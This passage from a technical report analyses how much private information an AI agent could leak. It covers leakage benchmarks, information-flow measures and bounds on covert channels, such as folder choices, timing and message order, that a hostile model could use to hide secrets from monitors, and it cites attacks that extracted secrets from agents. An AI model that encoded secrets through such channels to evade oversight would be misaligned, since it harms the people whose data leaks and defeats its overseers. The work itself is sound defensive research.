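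*CAPED* (2026) marks each planted item in advance as required or not, and weights the items so that a health condition counts for more than a shopping preference. *CI-Work* (2026) gives agents both sensitive and essential entries, and separately measures how much of the essential information they pass on. Without this second measure, an agent that says nothing would get a perfect score. In its results, models that conveyed more of the essential information also tended to leak more.

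Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that most of this work misapplies contextual integrity. They argue that benchmarks reduce it to preventing leakage, minimising data or obeying the law, whereas norms belong to a society and can be questioned on ethical grounds. They are right about any benchmark that claims to measure privacy as a whole. But to measure leakage, the office needs only a written list of who may learn what, and it can describe a leak as a breach of that list without claiming that the list is just.

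Subtracting permitted disclosures has two limits when the model may be hostile. First, an assistant may need to read a calendar entry to propose a meeting time, but this doesn't give it permission to send the entry, so the entry still counts toward the context exposure rate. Second, a permitted reply can leak other information. The letter to the pension provider could properly include the identity number but also reveal the medical fact through its choice of words.

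### Verbatim, partial and inferable disclosure

A reply that contains all nine digits of the identity number is a verbatim disclosure. A reply with only the last four is a partial disclosure. A remark about clinic visits that lets the recipient work out the medical fact is an inferable disclosure. The three types differ in harm and in how easily a test detects them, so the office should count each type separately. If only two of the 8 escaped items were verbatim, a search for exact strings would have found only those, and the office would have reported 0.05% instead of 0.2%.

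Published results show gaps of this size. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark in which agents holding private information try to reach agreement, GPT-4's rate of verbatim disclosure was 11.0% and its rate of partial disclosure was 48.8% when its instructions only implied that the information was private. The partial category also includes hints, so it mixes two of the three events. Ngong and colleagues scored the same scenarios with both a keyword search and a language model judge. For GPT-4.1, the search found an inappropriate flow in 61% of scenarios and the judge found one in 92%. Judges make mistakes too, but a difference this large suggests that the two methods counted different things.

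Inference also complicates the context exposure rate. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) presents tasks in which a sensitive conclusion follows only from several tool results combined. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent has to report a customer's loyalty points and also retrieves her purchases, which include prenatal vitamins and baby furniture. The agent could infer that she is pregnant, although this is not recorded anywhere. Across the ten agents tested, a follow-up question drew out the sensitive conclusion in an average of 53.3% of such cases, the highest rate for any kind of over-reading in the benchmark. For a fully compromised model, an item should therefore count as read once the context contains enough information to infer it.

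A message in a code that the model and the observer have agreed on fits none of the three categories. A search for the PIN, fragments of it or hints about it would have missed the lists of even numbers that gave it away. An output exposure rate therefore can't put an upper bound on what a hostile model has sent, however carefully someone defines the event.

### Two benchmarks with a model in common

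*PrivacyPeek* consists of 1,182 cases, each with an ordinary task and no attacker. In one, an agent must look up two of a patient's laboratory values, and the tool will return either those two fields or the whole record, including the patient's national identity number. The content exposure rate is the share of cases in which a tool result contains at least one sensitive item that the task doesn't require. It ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.2 3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

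This is close to a context exposure rate, but it counts cases instead of items and leaves out anything the task requires. If the office assistant did not need to read its 25 items, this measure would give 100% for the log above, not 62.5%.

After each task, Zhang and colleagues switched off the tools and asked the agent a pointed question about a sensitive item. The probe leakage rate, the share of cases in which the answer disclosed the item, ranged from 16.7% to 57.5%. It was higher than the content exposure rate for every agent. This was possible because in 13.0% of cases on average, an agent disclosed the item although the log had no record of the agent reading it. The agent may have guessed from the question, or the detector may have missed something. The benchmark provides no way to tell which.

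Agents volunteered much less sensitive information than they disclosed when asked. The published breakdown implies that Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed a sensitive item in its ordinary answer in about 23.1% of cases. Its exposure rate on the same set of cases is therefore 52.0%, 57.5% or 23.1%, depending on which event is counted.

Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2026), in *Whispers in the Machine*, avoided arguments about what is sensitive by turning confidentiality into a simple game. They put a secret string where the agent could find it, told the agent to keep it secret, and counted a leak if the exact string appeared in a message the attacker could see. They tried 14 attack strategies on ten agents in 20 scenarios. The scenarios varied which of four tools (email, notes, calendar and cloud storage) held the secret and which held the attacker's text. Every agent leaked under at least one attack.

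Someone could truthfully quote any of four leakage rates for Llama 3.1 70B, each measured under different conditions. The model leaked the secret in 22.4% of attacks when the secret was in its instructions and it had no tools, and in 63.0% when it had to fetch the secret with a single tool. A plain request, with the secret in all four tools, succeeded 39% of the time. With various defences switched on, attacks succeeded 24.35% of the time on average.

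Both teams also tested the smaller Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Zhang and colleagues, content exposure | Zhang and colleagues, probe leakage | Evertz and colleagues, secret string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Unneeded sensitive item in a tool result | Answer discloses the item in any form | Exact string in a message |
| Denominator | All 1,182 cases | All 1,182 cases | Attack attempts |
| Observer | None outside the system | Whoever asks the question | The attacker |
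| Conditions | Ordinary task, no attacker | Direct question after the task, tools off | Attack, with an instruction to keep the secret |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 28.5% | 14.6% without tools, 20.3% with one |

The 16.0% and the 14.6% measure different weaknesses, and neither can be calculated from the other. The 16.0% is the share of ordinary tasks in which the model read too much, and the 14.6% is the share of attacks in which it disclosed a string it already had.

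The teams also treated failures differently. In their main experiment, Evertz and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of trials in which a tool call failed. If 20 of 100 attempts leak and 10 others fail, excluding the failures raises the rate from 20% to 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues kept unfinished tasks in the denominator, which makes agents that often fail look safer. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest content exposure rate but completed only 54.5% of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also published rates for completed tasks alone, and the content exposure rate was then higher for all ten agents.

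*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that it makes sense to compare the success rates of two attacks only if the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Its main example is a paper that reported 31% for one method of attack and 89% for another, and concluded that the second was more effective. The first method had only one response per request to succeed with, while the second could pick the best of 392. *PrivacyPeek* and *Whispers in the Machine* never claimed to measure the same thing, so ranking their percentages in one list would be the reader's mistake.

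Comparisons are more reliable when one team varies one thing at a time. *Got a Secret?* (2026) measures what agents disclose unprompted on a simulated social platform, then adds adversarial posts and measures again with the same agent profiles and detector. The difference between the two rates can reasonably be attributed to the posts.

### Stating the rate in one sentence

A well-defined exposure rate fits into a sentence like this:

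> In [number] of [total number] [runs, items or attempts] ([percentage]) with [model, tools, instructions and any attacker], [event, and how the tester detected it] occurred in what [observer] could see, not counting [permitted disclosures].

The office's 6% result can be stated in full as "In 6 of 100 runs (6%), a judge found at least one of the 40 sensitive items, stated verbatim, partially or by implication, in replies that outside recipients could read. Each run handled one ordinary message with no attacker, and no disclosures were permitted." This wording makes clear that nobody checked the folders, so the rate doesn't cover the contractor.

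A report of a context exposure rate doesn't have to specify an outside observer, but it must state the limit that the software enforces: "In each of the same 100 runs, 25 of the 40 sensitive items (62.5%) entered the model's context, and the software would have let the model read all 40."

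## Measuring leakage in bits

An exposure rate counts each disclosure once, however much it reveals. Suppose one of the passwords in the mailbox is the random four-digit PIN of the office alarm. A reply that reveals the last digit leaves 1,000 possible PINs, while one that reveals the first three digits leaves only 10. A judge who counts partial disclosures would count each reply once. To distinguish them, the analyst has to measure how much an observer learns from each reply. Quantitative information flow, the branch of computer security that studies this problem, has several such measures, and the choice of measure can change which of two systems appears safer.

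### A secret, a prior and a table

The calculation starts with a secret X that has a known set of possible values. The prior, p(x), is the probability the observer assigns to each value x before seeing any output. The analyst then makes a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each output y the observer could see. Each cell holds p(y|x), the probability of output y when the secret is x, so every row adds up to 1.

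For the yes/no medical fact, suppose the observer notices only whether a reply is short or long:

| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Employee has the condition | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Employee does not | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the two rows were identical, nothing would leak. For a program that reveals the last digit of the PIN, the table has 10,000 rows and 10 columns. The program is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance, so each row has a 1 in the column for that PIN's last digit and 0 everywhere else.

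With an ordinary program, the analyst can work out the table from the code or estimate it from test runs. A fully compromised model chooses its own table and keeps it hidden. It is still easiest to define the measures for a known table first, then look for a limit that holds for every possible table.

### Four measures of one leak

Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) × H(X|y), summed over the outputs.

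The PIN starts with log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits of entropy. Whichever digit the program reveals, 1,000 equally likely PINs remain, which leaves 9.97 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 3.32 bits.

Min-entropy leakage measures the gain in the observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before the output, his best chance is V(X), the largest p(x). Afterwards it is, on average,

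V(X|Y) = Σ max p(x) × p(y|x), taking the largest product in each column and adding up the columns.

The leakage is log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)). For the PIN, the chance of guessing correctly in one try starts at 1 in 10,000. After the output is seen, each of the ten columns contributes 1/10,000 to that chance, raising it to 1 in 1,000. The ratio is 10, so the leakage is again log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

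One correct guess isn't always what the observer wants. In g-leakage, the analyst supplies a gain function g(w, x), the value to the observer of making guess w when the secret is x. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, give the general formulas. The expected gain from the best guess replaces the chance of being right:

V_g(X) = the largest value, over all guesses w, of Σ p(x) × g(w, x).

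The analyst computes the same quantity after each output, averages over the outputs, and takes log₂ of the ratio of that average to the original value. A burglar who can try three PINs before the alarm sounds sees his chance of success rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, a leakage of 3.32 bits. Someone who only wants the first digit has a one in ten chance both before and after, so his leakage is zero.

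Capacity removes the dependence on the prior. It is the largest leakage that a given table allows for any prior, and for min-entropy leakage it has a simple formula:

capacity = log₂ Σ max p(y|x), taking the largest entry in each column.

The PIN table has ten columns, each with a largest entry of 1, so its capacity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Claude Shannon's older version of capacity maximises mutual information instead. It is never larger than the min-entropy version, and the two are equal for deterministic programs.

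The measures agree so closely here because the PIN is random and the program is deterministic. Suppose instead that the office manager chose the PIN, and the observer gives her birthday a 9% chance and all other values equal chances. Revealing the last digit then raises the observer's chance of guessing correctly from 9% to only 9.08%. The min-entropy leakage falls to 0.013 bits, while the mutual information is still 3.28 bits.

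They also differ on the medical fact if one person in ten has the condition:

| Measure | Leakage from reply length |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.21 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 bits |
| g-leakage, if correctly identifying a person with the condition is worth ten times as much as correctly identifying one without it | 0.77 bits |
| Capacity (min-entropy version) | 0.85 bits |

The zero is correct but misleading. An observer who always guesses "no" is right nine times out of ten, and a long reply doesn't give him a better guess. But it does raise the probability of the condition from 10% to 50%, which matters a great deal to the employee. An insurer with the gain function in the third row does benefit, since his expected gain rises from 0.1 to 0.171.

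The min-entropy capacity is the safest of these figures to quote, because it is an upper bound on g-leakage for every prior and every gain function with values between 0 and 1. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) restates this result, known as the Miracle Theorem, and also proves a bound for facts that the program never handled. If the mailbox contains only clinic appointments, and the observer knows how appointments relate to illnesses, he still cannot learn more about the illness than the channel's capacity allows.

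### A pair of programs that mutual information misjudges

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) proposed min-entropy leakage when most researchers in the field used mutual information. Smith showed what was wrong with mutual information by comparing two programs that both handle a random secret of 8k bits. With k = 4, the secret has 32 bits, slightly more than the office's identity number.

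Program A outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. Program B always outputs the secret's last five bits.

For a deterministic program, mutual information equals the entropy of the output. Program A outputs 1 with probability 7/8 and each of 2²⁹ other values with probability 1/2³². Its mutual information is 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × 32, or about 4.17 bits. Program B has a mutual information of 5 bits, so A appears slightly safer.

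But program A reveals the entire secret one time in eight. After program B, the observer still has 2²⁷ candidates, so a single guess has about a 1 in 134 million chance of being right. Min-entropy leakage captures this difference, at about 29 bits for A and 5 for B. The gap grows with the size of the secret. For an 8k-bit secret, the mutual information is about k + 0.169 bits for A and k + 1 for B, while the min-entropy leakage is about 8k − 3 bits for A and k + 1 for B.

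Measuring leakage by the expected number of guesses doesn't help either. An observer needs about 1.6 billion guesses on average to find the secret after program A runs, and about 67 million after program B. Program A looks safer because seven times out of eight it reveals almost nothing, and those cases dominate the average.

Smith recognized that his measure doesn't settle every comparison. He gives a third program, C, which outputs everything except the last three bits. It also leaks 29 bits, but an observer with eight tries is certain to succeed against C, while his chance against A stays close to one in eight. Suppose instead that he gets one try, gains 1 if he is right, loses 1 if he is wrong, and may decline to guess. After program A, he guesses only when he knows the answer, for an expected gain of 1/8. After program C, a guess would be wrong seven times out of eight, so he declines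 and gains nothing. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues likewise found that a penalty for wrong guesses can reverse which of two channels leaks more.

The ratio is also undefined in the last example, because the observer would decline before seeing any output too, which makes his initial expected gain zero. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the two gains, which works with losses and can be expressed in money. In their example, 1,000 users each have a random 10-bit password, and a program reveals one of them. For an observer who wants the complete list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an observer who wants any one user's password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. The ratio gives 10 bits of leakage in both cases, but the difference is negligible for the first observer and 0.999 for the second.

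The difference between the chances of guessing a secret before and after a leak can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 matters far more than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although the difference is 0.3 in both cases. It seems best to report both chances, so that readers can calculate the difference or the ratio.

### Leakage from one output, and exposure of one secret

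Average leakage can be low even when some outputs reveal the whole secret. *Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (Chu, Hashimoto and Seki, 2019) gives the example of a program that reads a secret random number from 0 to 255. If the number is below 16, the program outputs the number plus 8. Otherwise it outputs 8. Any output from 9 to 23 reveals the secret completely, leaking all 8 bits. An output of 8 leaves 241 candidates and leaks 0.087 bits. The average is about 0.55 bits.

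For deterministic programs, Chu and colleagues measure the leakage of a single output y as log₂(1/p(y)), where p(y) is the output's probability, so rare outputs leak more. The more obvious method, subtracting the entropy after the output from the entropy before it, can give a negative answer. In their example, one value of the secret has a probability of 87.5% and two others have 6.25% each. An output that rules out the likely value raises the entropy from 0.67 bits to 1, a leakage of −0.33 bits by subtraction, even though the observer has learned something important. Their formula gives 3 bits for the same output.

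It is also possible to measure how far a model has given away one particular secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, did this for secrets in training data and called their measure exposure. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training text of a small language model. After training, they calculated the probability the model gave to the sentence with each possible nine-digit number in it, and ranked the numbers from most to least probable:

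exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

A secret that ranks first among a billion candidates has an exposure of 29.9 bits, one that ranks thousandth has 19.9, and one that ranks last has zero. The formula also applies to the PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which an observer ranked PINs by how well they explained a model's lists of numbers. Of the 50 PINs, 24 ranked first, which is an exposure of 13.3 bits, and 36 ranked in the top five, which is at least 11 bits.

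Exposure is a secret's position in a ranking, on a logarithmic scale, not a share of items or runs. It can be high even when the model has never output the secret. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the planted number ranked first, yet the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, not the planted number's first digit, 2. A user who accepted the most likely continuation would not have seen the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to study models after further training, and for this reason it measures recovery of the secret separately.

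The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so a secret that ranks first out of 100 scores only 6.6 bits. Even a model that has memorised nothing gives a median exposure of 1 bit and an average of about 1.4, because the secret's rank is then random.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails. They inserted random phrases into its training data between one and 10,000 times. Phrases inserted rarely had negligible exposure, and even those inserted 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits, far too low for their extraction methods to work. A score of 10 places a phrase in the top thousandth of the candidates. They describe such a phrase as 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative, but a rank doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are.

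A hostile model could memorize a secret and still give it an unremarkable probability whenever someone tests it, so low exposure is evidence against memorization only if the model doesn't adjust its outputs to hide secrets.

### The most that any table can leak

One limit on leakage requires no knowledge of the table. Let N be the number of different outputs the observer could see. Every p(y|x) is a probability, so it is at most 1, and replacing it with 1 can only increase the sum:

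V(X|Y) = Σ max p(x) × p(y|x) ≤ Σ max p(x) = N × V(X).

The last step holds because the sum has N terms, all equal to V(X). Dividing by V(X) and taking logarithms gives

min-entropy leakage ≤ log₂ N.

The proof holds for any prior over the secret and any way the model chooses its outputs. The model may use any code, randomize its outputs, or save its rarest output for its most valuable secret. Smith showed that the leakage is exactly log₂ N when the program is deterministic and the secret is uniformly random, so no lower limit holds in general.

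The same argument works for g-leakage if no gain is negative, with V_g in place of V. Mutual information has the same limit, because it cannot exceed the entropy of the output, which is at most log₂ N. A contractor who sees one of four folders therefore learns at most 2 bits by any of the three measures. N must count every outcome the observer can distinguish, including delays and silence. For a real interface, counting these outcomes correctly is most of the work in calculating an upper bound.

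### Adding up repeated observations

If the observer sees n outputs with N possibilities each, he sees one of at most Nⁿ sequences. The theorem then limits the leakage to n × log₂ N bits, so the limits for separate messages can be added. The actual leakage may be much smaller. A program that reveals the last digit of the PIN twice leaks nothing the second time, but a hostile program can give away the PIN in four messages by revealing a different digit each time.

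Smith illustrates this with two kinds of yes/no test. One checks whether the secret equals a given guess, as a login program does. The other checks whether the secret is larger than a given number. A single test of either kind has two possible outcomes and a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. For a login program, this means that the observer's chance of guessing the PIN doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The 0.00014 bits for a rejected PIN is the leakage from that outcome alone. Ten equality tests have only 11 possible outcomes, because the observer either finds the PIN on one of the ten attempts or does not, so they leak 3.46 bits in total. Ten well-chosen size comparisons have 1,024 possible outcomes and leak 10 bits, and four more are enough to identify the PIN.

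The leakage of a single step doesn't show how a long series will behave. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) studies how leakage grows over time in deterministic, finite-state systems where the observer can also act. The capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs the observer could see by following the best strategy. Mestel proved that capacity grows either logarithmically or linearly with time, and gave an efficient way to tell which. He regards logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous.

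In the office example, a model that could only choose whether and when to send a single alert would have 201 possible histories over 200 messages, or about 7.7 bits. A model that chooses one of four folders for every message has 4²⁰⁰ possible histories, or 400 bits.

Randomness can also make leakage add up slowly. Kawamoto and colleagues model repeated observations of one secret by multiplying the probabilities in its row, which is correct if chance affects each output separately. Suppose the medical fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the observer sees three replies whose lengths follow the earlier table. One reply raises his chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 90%, and a majority vote over three raises it to 97.2%. One reply therefore leaks 0.85 bits, while all three together leak only 0.96. A hostile model that keeps notes can coordinate its outputs, so the analyst shouldn't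 count on leakage adding up this slowly unless the randomness comes from outside the model.

### Bits per query and the number of queries

The calculation can also run backwards, from the leakage per query to the number of queries an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum for a secret with K equally likely values, when each query leaks I bits of mutual information and the attacker accepts a probability ε of failure:

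number of queries ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) ÷ I.

For the nine-digit identity number and a 10% chance of failure, this comes to 25.9 ÷ I queries. The attacker needs at least 13 queries at 2 bits per query and about 260 at 0.1 bits.

The paper's main theorem is a shorter formula, log₂(1/ε) ÷ I, which fails for some targets even though it is stated for all of them. If one truthful answer settles a yes/no fact, the attacker needs only that one query, which leaks 1 bit, but the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for an error of 1 in 1,000. The longer version avoids this problem.

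Kaneko and Baldwin tested the inverse relation on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacker tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain forbidden content, or recover text that a model had been trained to forget. In every setting the attacker saw the model's answer, and in some also its reasoning, the probabilities of its words, or both. For each setting, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded. They then plotted the number of queries against this estimate on logarithmic scales. An exact inverse relation would give a line with a slope of −1.

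Attacks that adapted to the model's earlier responses gave average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 for the seven models. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request gave slopes from −0.32 to 0.26, because they did not use what leaked. An attacker who saw only answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing word probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

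This is good evidence that adaptive attacks need fewer queries in proportion to how much each response leaks, but weaker evidence for the exact minimum. The estimates of mutual information are lower bounds, so the true leakage could be higher and the true minimum lower. They also measure information about whether the attack succeeds, a yes/no outcome, so the experiment didn't directly test the formula for a secret with a billion values.

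An office that assumes a hostile model can't use a leakage rate measured on a well-behaved one. It can put the channel's capacity in the formula instead, or get a tighter answer by counting the possible output sequences. With four possible outputs per message, 14 messages have 4¹⁴ possible sequences, about 268 million. This gives an attacker at most a 27% chance of guessing the identity number, so succeeding 90% of the time takes at least 15 messages.

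### When a few bits do serious harm

All these calculations treat bits as interchangeable, so they are open to Schroeder de Witt's objection that a capable sender will use its few bits on the most damaging fact. A badly written program doesn't select which secrets it leaks, so what gets out under a tight limit is usually unimportant. Two capable agents also don't have to use any of the channel's capacity to agree on what the message is about, so the channel only has to carry the answer.

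In the office, a message with two possible outcomes can leak at most 1 bit. That can be enough to reveal the medical fact, but it would raise an outsider's chance of guessing the identity number only from one in a billion to two in a billion.

Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit in bits also limits harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to leak according to the consequences.
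- The sender and the receiver have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact.

An analyst who assumes a fully compromised model cannot rely on the first two conditions, since the model serves an attacker and the observer knows its code. The third still protects long secrets, because a 2-bit message is far too small to carry a 29.9-bit identity number. But the medical fact has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and only 0.47 bits if it is true of one person in ten. A noiseless channel can carry at least one full bit unless it has only one possible output, in which case it carries nothing. It therefore cannot meet the third condition for a yes/no fact unless the office closes it.

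The third condition is too weak even if the office adds noise. Suppose the surrounding software lets one long reply through with a probability of 30% and otherwise shortens it. A hostile model tries to send a long reply only if the employee has the condition. The capacity of this channel is log₂ 1.3, or 0.38 bits, which is below the entropy of 0.47 bits. Yet a long reply proves that the employee has the condition, and the observer gets this proof for 30% of the employees who have it. Capacity below the entropy prevents the model from sending the fact reliably, but not from sending it some of the time. The better requirement is the stricter one that Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in the same paper, that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact.

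g-leakage answers a good part of the objection, because it lets the analyst give the medical fact a high value. Suppose a blackmailer would gain £10,000 by threatening an employee who has the condition and lose £2,000 by threatening one who doesn't. With only the one-in-ten prior, he would lose £800 on average, so he leaves everyone alone. If a one-bit message tells him the truth, he expects to gain £1,000 per employee. The analyst can also replace the blackmailer's profit with the employee's loss, which is usually closer to what the office cares about.

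Schroeder de Witt responds to this work by objecting that the analyst has to fix the values in advance, whereas strategic agents choose whichever fact has the greatest effect. The Miracle Theorem partly answers this objection because it covers every gain function without negative values, including ones the analyst never thought of. For all of them, a channel with a capacity of b bits can multiply the observer's expected gain by at most 2ᵇ. How much that matters depends on the expected gain before the leak, since quadrupling a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a secret leaves it negligible, while doubling a chance of one half makes the guess certain.

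To turn a limit in bits into a limit on harm, someone has to specify how much harm each disclosure would do, and those numbers can't be derived from a theorem. The analyst must also consider facts that aren't separate items in the mailbox, such as whether any employee is ill or whether the unsent bid is below a rival's. Without that work, the office should assume that a noiseless channel of even one bit can disclose the most damaging yes/no fact that anyone could work out from the mailbox.

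## Calculating the most a hostile model could send

A model can leak at most log₂ N bits to an observer who can tell N outputs apart, so we can calculate an upper bound for a real interface by counting these outputs, including those that don't look like output.

### From an interface to a number

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose an observer, or a group of observers who might compare notes, and list every outcome they could tell apart after one message.
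2. Take log₂ of the number of outcomes.
3. Multiply by the number of messages the model handles after it has read the secret.
4. Do the same for every other channel these observers can see, and add the totals.

Limits for separate channels can be added in the same way as limits for separate messages. The total may be too high if some combinations of outcomes can't occur, but it is never too low.

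The contractor can see a message arrive in one of four folders, or see nothing happen to it. That makes five possible outcomes, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per message. The earlier figure of 2 bits left out the possibility of no action. Thirteen messages allow 5¹³ sequences, about 1.22 billion, which is enough to give every nine-digit identity number its own sequence. Twelve messages allow only 244 million, so the contractor would guess the number correctly at most 24% of the time. At 200 messages a day, 13 arrive in about half an hour.

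This count assumes that the contractor sees nothing else. Suppose he can also see the second at which each message was filed, and the model may take up to a minute. Four folders times 60 seconds, plus no action, makes 241 outcomes, or 7.91 bits per message, so four messages are enough for the identity number. If the software hides the times but lets the model file ten waiting messages in any order, the order alone can carry log₂ 10!, or 21.8 bits. If the software rejects an invalid folder name and asks again, and the delay shows whether the model needed one, two or three attempts, each message has 13 outcomes instead of five.

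Ordinary code can remove these extras by holding each action until exactly one minute after its message arrived, releasing actions in the order the messages arrived, and treating a late or invalid answer as no action. This delays the office's filing by only a minute and limits the contractor to five outcomes again.

### Free text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a reply of up to 500 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits. Counting the shorter replies, including an empty one, adds almost nothing, because there are 100,000 times as many possible replies of 500 tokens as of 499.

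The bound is true, but it rules out almost nothing. Even if all 40 sensitive items were as large as the identity number, they would total about 1,200 bits, and one reply could carry nearly seven times that much. Shortening replies doesn't help much, since two tokens can carry 33.2 bits, which is enough for the identity number.

Most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, which a filter would stop. But even if a perfect filter left only two acceptable choices at each position, the reply could carry 500 bits, or 16 identity numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) argues that bounds per token are more useful against the theft of a model's own weights, because a file that large takes a long time to send out through ordinary replies.

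### Keeping the secret away from the channel

The most effective way to lower the bound is to keep an item, and everything that depends on it, out of the context, because a model can't send what it hasn't read. For the medical fact, this means keeping out appointment emails and stored notes too, and making sure the software's choice of what to show the model doesn't depend on the fact.

Filing a message doesn't usually require searching the mailbox. The office could therefore run two copies of the model, one that reads only the incoming message and picks a folder, and another that can search the mailbox and writes replies. From the folder choices, the contractor could still learn up to 2.32 bits about each incoming message, but nothing about the 40 items, provided that the copies share no notes and the message contains none of the items. Another reason for the split is that, according to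 *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), giving the sensitive tools to specific agents reduces how much useful work security rules block.

The model's context also limits how much it can leak. If the only secret there is the yes/no medical fact, the model can leak at most one bit about the mailbox, even through a reply that could carry 8,300 bits.

### Menus and message limits

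For replies, the software could offer the model 20 standard letters and send its own copy of the one the model picks. Including the option of not replying, there are 21 outcomes, so the model can send at most 4.39 bits. This limit holds for any model because the software accepts only the number of a letter. The count must also include every way of filling in a blank. If one letter offers an appointment at any of 40 times, there are 60 outcomes and the limit is 5.91 bits. A blank for a sentence in the model's own words would bring back most of the free-text problem.

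| What the observer sees | Most per message | Messages needed for the identity number |
|---|---|---|
| A free reply of up to 500 tokens | 8,300 bits | 1 |
| Folder, with filing time to the second | 7.91 bits | 4 |
| One of 20 standard letters, or none | 4.39 bits | 7 |
| Folder or no action, at a fixed time | 2.32 bits | 13 |
| The same, from a model that can't read the mailbox | 0 bits about the 40 items | No number is enough |

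Limiting the number of messages reduces leakage by limiting the number of possible sequences. To keep the contractor's chance of guessing the identity number below one in a million, the model may file only four messages after reading the number, because four messages allow 625 possible sequences and five allow 3,125. If the software keeps notes, messages in later sessions also count towards the limit. A limit this tight is practical for a password that the office can change afterwards, but hardly for an identity number, which lasts a lifetime. It doesn't protect the medical fact, because a single message is enough to reveal it.

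### Rewriting what the model wrote

The software can also let the model write freely and then replace the text with a standard form. If trusted software computes the final output from the model's text alone, perhaps with random numbers of its own, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the final output leaks no more about the secret than the original text did. Anyone who had the original could run the same program on it, so they could learn at least as much from the original as from the final output. The guarantee no longer holds if the rewriting program also reads the mailbox.

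To get a number from the inequality, the analyst has to count the standard forms. A second language model that paraphrases every reply satisfies the inequality as long as it receives only the reply, but there are so many possible paraphrases that the count gives no useful limit.

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (October 2026), Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues tested a standard form with very few possible values. A small language model read invented incident records and wrote short messages, from which a fixed program extracted one of 16 destinations. Each record also held a yes/no fact that wasn't needed for routing. When the model was hostile, a decoder recovered this fact from the messages in all 8,192 test rounds. The researchers then used software to replace each message with a fixed text for its destination, or with a single word if it named no valid destination. The decoder's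 success rate fell to 49.95%, which is chance level, and the receiving program's decisions stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons.

A message with 17 possible values can carry at most log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits, but most of that is the destination, which the receiver is supposed to learn. The limit on the private fact is much lower. Let r be the share of incidents that the sender misroutes, and suppose the fact is equally likely to be true or false for each correct destination. The correct destination then reveals nothing about the fact, so the sender can leak it only by misrouting, and no decoder can be right more than ½ + r of the time. If an observer's best guess about a yes/no fact is wrong with probability q, at least 2q bits of uncertainty remain. Here q is at least ½ − r, so at least 1 − 2r bits remain and at most 2r bits leak. The hostile sender misrouted 115 of the 8,192 incidents, or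 1.40%, which gives a limit of 0.028 bits. With a 95% allowance for sampling error, the limit is 0.033 bits.

The formula holds for every sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver, but the 0.028-bit limit depends on an error rate that a hostile model could raise after the test. At a 10% error rate, the limit would be 0.2 bits. The 0.028-bit limit also covers only one message. If a series of messages depends on the same fact, the limits add up, and after 36 messages the total exceeds one bit and no longer rules out any amount of leakage.

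The office could check its folders in a similar way if every message had exactly one correct folder. If a message fits two folders equally well, the model can choose either without anyone recording an error. Even a low error rate leaves room for a leak. Suppose the model misfiles four of the day's 200 messages, or 2%. There are about 65 million ways to choose the four and 256 combinations of wrong outcomes for them. Together, these choices can carry 34 bits, more than the identity number holds.

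### Noise and differential privacy

Random noise lowers the bound if trusted software adds it after the model has made its choice. Suppose the software replaced one filing decision in ten with a different one at random. The largest entry in each of the leakage table's five columns would fall from 1 to 0.9, which would lower the capacity from 2.32 bits to log₂ 4.5, or 2.17 bits. This would remove 0.15 bits, but the office would misfile a tenth of its mail.

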